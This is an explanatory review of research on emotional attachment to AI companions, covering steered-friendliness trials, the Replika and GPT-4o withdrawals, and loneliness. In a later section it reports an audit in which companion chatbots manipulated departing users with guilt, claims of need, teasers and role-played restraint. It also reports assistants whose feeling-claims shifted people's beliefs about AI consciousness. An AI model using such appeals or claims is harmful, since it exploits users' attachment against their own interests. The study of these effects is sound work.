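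The friendly versions remained more engaging at the end. People still liked them, though slightly less than at first, and were sadder to lose them.

The decline in feeling understood may also depend on the assistant. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which used a version of GPT-4o, people felt more understood by the assistant with repeated use. Llama-3.1-70B is older and weaker than the models in most commercial products, and people may have run into its limits after twenty conversations.

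The clearest sign of a changed preference is the higher intention to seek AI companionship, because the researchers also asked about this before the trial and adjusted for the answers. The topic of conversation had a separate effect, with people who discussed personal matters scoring 7.5 points higher than those who debated policy. People who were sadder to finish also had stronger intentions, so Kirk and her co-authors suggest that contact with such an assistant could create demand for more of it. But this last link is only a correlation, and people who enjoy AI company may score higher on both.

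### The most appealing dose

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI company all peaked when λ, the friendliness setting, was 0.5, and were lower at 1. The replies at 1 were still coherent, so a loss of quality doesn't explain the drop. The researchers compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. An assistant that talks about its childhood may put people off in a similar way.

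Commercial models seem to be moving towards the most appealing level of relationship-seeking. Kirk and her co-authors sent 100 test messages to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 rate how relationship-seeking the replies were on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the researchers' own model with λ at 0.28, roughly halfway between the unmodified version and the most appealing one.

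The trend is clear, but its place on the dose scale is less certain. The peak, 0.5, was the best of only five settings, so the true optimum could be somewhat lower or higher. The rating also covers only one reply to each message, and a model that seems warm at first may behave differently after 20 conversations. The analysis does not establish why the models became friendlier, though training on users' immediate approval would be one likely reason.

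### Saying goodbye

People's ratings of their own sadness might not match how they behave, so the researchers added a behavioral test at the end. They told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the assistant or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who finished immediately, which suggests that the choice partly reflected attachment.

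On average, however, people with friendly versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with distant ones. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly version, but also fairly common with the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the others. Some of them may have hoped for a warmer farewell. The test therefore only partly supports the ratings.

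Some people also say goodbye to a machine out of politeness. To estimate how many, Kirk and colleagues gave the single-session group the same choice. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, though they describe people as twice as likely to do so. If 44% said goodbye after a month, then about 28% probably did so to an assistant they had met less than an hour earlier. Politeness could therefore account for a large part of the 44%.

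### Beliefs about whether AI is conscious

The friendly versions also changed what people believed about AI in general. At the end of the month, the friendly versions raised participants' ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 11.0 points. Participants then answered five questions about what assistants are really like, such as whether they have emotions, know that they exist, or feel upset when insulted. The friendly versions raised the average answer by 4.93 points. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious.

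The first result may mean only that the friendly versions acted more like a person. The second is a change in a factual belief about assistants in general, not just the one people used. A simple explanation is that people partly believed what the friendly versions told them. Those versions repeatedly implied that they had feelings by simulating emotions and claiming experiences of their own. But these claims were very poor evidence of consciousness, since the researchers could make them more or less common by changing a single number.

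A single session had no detectable effect a month later on this belief (0.88 points) or on the intention to seek AI companionship (1.29 points). Kirk and her co-authors conclude that changing people's general beliefs about AI takes repeated conversations. However, the month-long group answered on the day of their final conversation, while the single-session group answered about a month after theirs. One conversation might have had an effect that faded, and the effect of twenty might fade too. Asking some of the single-session group on the day of their conversation would have helped to show whether it had no effect or one that faded.

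Chen and colleagues expect attachment to make people easier to persuade, and the trial may eventually show whether it does. Every week, participants also talked with their assistant about moral dilemmas and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers plan to publish those results separately.

### One more person in 23

The researchers also looked for participants whose liking and wanting had diverged. They fitted a trend line for each participant's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the assistant) and another for their wanting (separation distress), then grouped participants by whether each line went up or down.

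| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers call the combination of falling liking and rising wanting a dependency profile. It was more common among people with friendly versions, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The published figures imply that about 21% of people with distant versions had this profile, which, combined with the odds ratio, gives about 25% for friendly versions. The difference is a little over 4 percentage points, or about one more person with the profile for every 23 who get a friendly version instead of a distant one.

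The difference is only just significant. The researchers used a one-sided test of whether friendly versions made the profile more common, and found a p-value of 0.025. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. The result is stronger when people who had a friendly version and also discussed personal matters are compared with people who debated policy with a distant one. In that comparison, one more person in 11 has the profile, equivalent to a rise from roughly 18% to 27%.

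The "dependency" profile is based only on the direction of two lines. A woman whose enjoyment falls from 80 to 78 over the month while her sadness on Fridays rises from 10 to 13 would fit it, although she still enjoys the conversations and hardly minds when they end. A man who is equally miserable without the assistant from the first week to the last may not fit it. The classification doesn't require anyone to lose control of their use, neglect work or friends, or suffer any harm. The line for wanting also rests on only four weekly ratings, the last of which was unusual.

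Wanting an assistant more while liking it less was rarer than chance would predict. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both if the two changes were unrelated, but only 23% did. People who came to like their assistant less were therefore less likely than others to want it more, so wanting and liking still tended to move together. Liking also fell on average with the friendly versions and rose with the distant ones, so the groups would differ somewhat in how often the combination appeared even if friendliness had no special effect on dependency.

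The profile is better for describing trends than for counting people with a problem. A study of dependency would need to measure how much people use an assistant when they aren't paid to, whether they have tried to cut down, and what they give up to use it.

### No measurable benefit to wellbeing

Attachment to an assistant is not necessarily a concern if the assistant makes people's lives better. Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

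The friendly versions did not improve either score compared with the distant ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out all but very small effects in a general population. The friendly versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

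It is harder to judge whether four weeks with any assistant is better than none, because the only comparison group had a single session. People who discussed personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as that group. People who debated policy did slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations, but the midpoint of the published range, 0.08 to 0.25, is higher than that, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. People willing to debate politics every day for a month may also differ from those who signed up for one session.

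The comparison between the two topics is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The difference is tiny, but it goes against the hope that talking about one's problems with an assistant every day would help. The researchers suggest that these conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have spent better.

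### People who chose to talk more

A second large trial also assigned people to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

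The assigned conditions had no significant effects. But people who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, not its length, so the results don't establish that heavy use made participants lonelier. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he may become lonelier, go out less and talk to the chatbot for an hour every night. Long conversations will then coincide with loneliness in his data, even if the chatbot had no effect or made his evenings slightly more bearable. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start doesn't solve this, because the break-up came later. People who already tend to rely on others, or on their phones, may also use the chatbot more and score higher on dependence.

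The link is still a useful warning sign because it suggests that heavy chatbot users are, on average, worse off. To find out whether chatbot use is the cause, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot for five minutes or an hour a day, or randomly offer some heavy users a daily limit.

The lack of significant effects from the assigned conditions also calls for caution. With about 330 people for each kind of topic, the trial could easily have missed a difference as small as the 0.06 standard deviations that Kirk and colleagues found with about 1,000 people per group. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one changed anyone's loneliness.

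### A companion app compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The games serve as a control because they also involve sitting alone with a device and typing words, so any difference between the groups should come from the chatbot's companionship rather than from screen time. Participants sent screenshots to prove they had done the task, and 155 completed the study.

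Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the games, but with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have detected only a fairly large effect. People who talked to Replika felt a stronger desire for company or support after one week (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three.

Participants who wanted company at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their social lives, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn increases its effect on their other relationships. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Seeing it as humanlike was also unrelated to scores on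 the separate social health questionnaire, so the reported benefits may exist mainly in people's impressions.

They also describe two earlier studies relevant to liking and wanting. In one from 2021, 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot called Mitsuku and found it less socially attractive over time, which fits the decline in liking that Kirk and her co-authors found. In the other, a five-week study of 149 people, those who used assistants for emotional and social conversations grew more attached to them but not more dependent, and became fonder of spending time with other people. This suggests that attachment can grow without replacing human company, at least for a few weeks.

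### After the trial

None of the three trials reports how people felt after losing access to their assistant. In the study by Kirk and her co-authors, participants in the month-long group gave their last answers on the final day, around the time they learned that the servers would shut down. The separation distress they reported is therefore sadness at the moment of parting, which could have faded within days. The single-session group answered again a month later, but few people would miss an assistant after one conversation. Fang and her co-authors report outcomes only for the four weeks of use.

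Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants four weeks after the study ended. Both Replika and the word games were still available, so the follow-up tested whether people had formed a habit, not how they responded to losing access. Sixty-five people from each group replied. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had continued to use it after the study, and only six were still using it at the follow-up. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had continued to play, and 26 were still playing at the follow-up.

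The word games are hard to match, since millions of people choose to play them every day. But the result shows that most people who talk to a companion app because a researcher pays them will stop once the payments end. It also gives reason to doubt that a 5.83-point increase in the intention to seek AI companionship would lead many people to act on it. However, Replika and the steered Llama model are different products, and the six people who kept using Replika may be the ones the concerns about attachment apply to. People who sought out a companion themselves and have used it for a year may also react differently when a company changes or withdraws it.

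## When a companion is changed or withdrawn

The month-long trials measured how sad people were to part from an assistant that researchers had given them. Companies sometimes withdraw an assistant that people chose themselves and have used for months or years. Users' reactions to these losses are evidence of how attached people become in ordinary use, although the losses aren't assigned at random and researchers mostly hear from people who complain.

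### Replika in February 2023

The companion app Replika used to let subscribers have sexual conversations with their chatbot, a feature known as erotic role-play. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with theirs. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Chatbots that had returned people's advances now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

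*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts written in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika.

| | Before the removal | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

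The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% and stayed above its earlier level almost every day until the end of February. The share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the change.

Other researchers often cite the fivefold rise in mental health posts. De Freitas and colleagues describe the comparison of posts as correlational, but *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the rise as part of the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm users' mental health. The number of these posts rose from 4 to 63. The forums also became four times as busy, so the people posting in February may have differed from those posting in January. In total, 3,784 people posted, a tiny part of the 2.5 million active users the paper reports for the app.

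Some of the grief was about the chatbot. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, they found that 65 did express sadness, 60 connected it with changes in the person's Replika, and 40 connected it with losing the Replika altogether. Many others were angry as customers, since posts mentioning refunds were five times as common as posts with mental health terms. The posts end before the company restored the old version, so they can't show how long the distress lasted or whether the restoration ended it.

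The researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, these users expected to mourn Replika (64) more than their favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected to mourn it more than their favourite app or car, but to be about equally disappointed to lose any of the three. The volunteers came from Replika's online communities, where the most devoted users are likely to be.

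### Changes that people only imagined

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that the company had updated their app that day. Some read that their companion behaved as before, and others read that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Expected mourning was 8.5 points in the first group and 50.6 in the second.

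The difference fell from 42 to 23 points when the scenario also allowed people to return to the old version. About 40% of this drop occurred because people whose companion had not changed expected to mourn more when they had that option. The researchers suggest that the offer made these people suspect a hidden change. Letting people go back therefore seems to help, but by less than the 19-point drop suggests.

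In a further experiment, 302 users expected to mourn somewhat even if their companion improved. Expected mourning averaged 13.9 points with no change, 21.4 if the companion had become better at understanding language, and 40.0 if it could now be in love with hundreds of other users at once. Users may thus feel a loss when a company makes what it considers an upgrade. These are all predictions about an imaginary event, and people may misjudge how they would feel.

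### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

A similar change affected ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Most users lost access to it at once. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

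After GPT-4o was restored, users who chose it sometimes got answers from another model. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. People who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support were therefore especially likely to notice a change.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work elsewhere and preferred its conversational style and warmth. Since then it had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retirement went ahead and that developers could still use the model through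 the API, which let them build their own software on it. But according to Wu, on 17 February the company removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, leaving an older version from November 2024.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people would have liked to keep the model. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers could select a model. If, for illustration, one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also leaves out free users who had used GPT-4o every day when it was the default but could no longer select it, and people who used it only once a week. However, some people who still chose it may have wanted it for work and felt no attachment to it.

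### What the protesters objected to

Many protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed some attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a workflow built around it. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

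Others objected mainly to having no say in the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI made the change, and suddenly removing any popular product might have caused similar anger.

Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 original posts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, so the percentages depend on how well it recognised each reason.

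Comments gathered elsewhere show the same mixture. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user reports crying all morning, while an English-speaking user complains that the new model reasons badly and contradicts itself. A Reddit user paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) felt better after finding older models still available in the settings. Many protesters called the newer models cold, but according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no earlier published study was known to have tested this complaint.

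All these people chose to post, and a few posted a lot. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged almost ten posts each. If ChatGPT had even 100 million users on a given day, the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o would number 100,000, many times more than the accounts that posted. Lai also points out that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage. Protesters who want a company to reverse a decision have a particular reason to exaggerate. The posts show that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but they don't show what share of its users were.

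### Whether the attachment faded or moved

Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement in February 2026, then gradually declined, though it had not stopped by the end of March. The decline might mean that people missed the model less, or that they had found a substitute or given up on a failed campaign.

The posts contain little evidence of people moving to another system. Wu found that only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also found few accounts of moving. Lai attributes this to people seeing their companion as inseparable from the model, so that copying its personality to another service made no sense to them. That fits the remark about Rui. However, people who had happily moved to a competitor would have had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so posts with that hashtag are a poor place to look for them.

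Attachment to a companion can sometimes carry over to a new version of it. According to Lai's summary of interpretations that Jaime Banks collected, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service when the companion app Soulmate closed. These tended to be users who thought its personality could be moved. Others grieved for it as they would for someone who had died. Banks's study describes different ways of coping but doesn't establish how common each is among companion users.

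None of this research follows the same users from before a removal until months afterwards. A company could run such a study by retiring a model a month later for a randomly chosen half of its users. Comparing the two groups' loneliness and mood during that month would show how much the loss hurt. The company could later survey both groups to find out who still missed the model and what people now used instead.

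### Emotional appeals at goodbye

People may stay with a companion because they are attached to it, but an app can also give them reasons to stay just as they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether users say goodbye before leaving. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, 11% to 23% included a goodbye, and the share could exceed half among very long ones. An app can therefore often tell when someone is about to leave.

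The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times on each app. The paper calls these 1,200 simulated goodbyes "real farewells". Two researchers judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. They found such pressure in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five is 37.4%, the figure usually quoted. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

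To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4, then told them to say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or an appeal copied from the apps, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The table shows how often the apps used each kind of appeal and what effect it had in the experiment.

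| Companion's reply | Share of the apps' appeals | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 |
| Hints that it has something more to say | 16% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Restrains the user, for example by grabbing an arm | 13% | 63 | 1.6 |

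Another 3% of the appeals ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiment didn't test. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined several tactics. The paper's headline claim that appeals increase engagement by up to 14 times applies only to the number of messages. The time people spent rose about sixfold at most, from 16 seconds to 98.

Much of that time was not voluntary in the ordinary sense. In 250 conversations where people answered an appeal, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. A second experiment with 1,160 people tested only the hint that the companion had something more to say. The hint made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the control group did. It worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. Curiosity and good manners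 can keep someone talking to a companion they have just met, so a long session is weak evidence of attachment.

The neutral farewell ended the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" invites an answer from almost anyone. Participants also hadn't decided for themselves when to leave. The experiments measured a few extra minutes at most and did not check whether anyone came back the next day. Regular users might be more susceptible because they care about the companion, or less susceptible because they have seen the trick before.

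The audit does not establish that the companies designed these appeals. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover may object to a goodbye because that is its role. But companies have some reason to leave the appeals in place. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the companion said it needed the user and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. After the hint about one more thing, the appeal that kept people longest, the average was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply.

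### Loneliness before and after companionship

People also grieve for friends and pets, so grief at losing a companion does not show that having one was harmful. Some evidence of dependence predates any removal. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarises an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts about Replika, written between 2017 and 2021. Users described the chatbot as a source of comfort and encouragement, but some also felt that it had needs they had to look after.

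Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether loneliness tends to come before or after companionship with a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). At each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people may not have regarded the chatbot as a companion.

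In the study, people who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and increased use tended to precede greater isolation at the next survey. But the study measured isolation with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, while using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore more consistent than the evidence for the reverse.

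The researchers also asked about events such as moving house or ending a relationship. After a break-up, people tended to feel less connected but not to use chatbots more, so break-ups are a less likely explanation for the link between chatbot use and feeling less connected. Slower changes, such as drifting apart from friends or becoming depressed, could still affect both. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

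A four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults by the research network CESifo found that talking to chatbots could leave people lonelier even when they thought the conversations had gone well, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers at Stanford analysed conversations from more than 1,000 Character.AI users and found that people with few social contacts who used it to make virtual friends had poor well-being, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). If isolated people are more likely to seek out chatbots, as Folk and Dunn found, some of these users were probably doing badly before they began. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, two of the Stanford researchers, Zhang and Zhao, suggest that confiding in a chatbot may help less than confiding in a person because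 a chatbot can't confide in return.

Users report benefits too. In interviews that Wu cites, 18 Replika users described their relationships as rewarding and valued a companion that did not judge them. De Freitas and other colleagues tested whether companions affect loneliness, partly by having people talk to one for 15 minutes a day over a week. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that companions eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users and found no direct link between how much people used a companion and how lonely they were. Some users seemed to gain confidence from their companion, while others were at risk of withdrawing from people.

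These findings could all be true if a conversation relieves loneliness for an evening but, over several months, replaces some contact with other people. They may also describe different users, because a companion could help someone who has friends to practise with and harm someone who has none. The removals of Replika's role-play and GPT-4o could have tested the first explanation. If a companion had been keeping its users from other people, those who lost it and didn't find a replacement should have become less lonely once their grief had passed. The studies of these removals used public posts and imagined scenarios, and did not measure whether users became less lonely.
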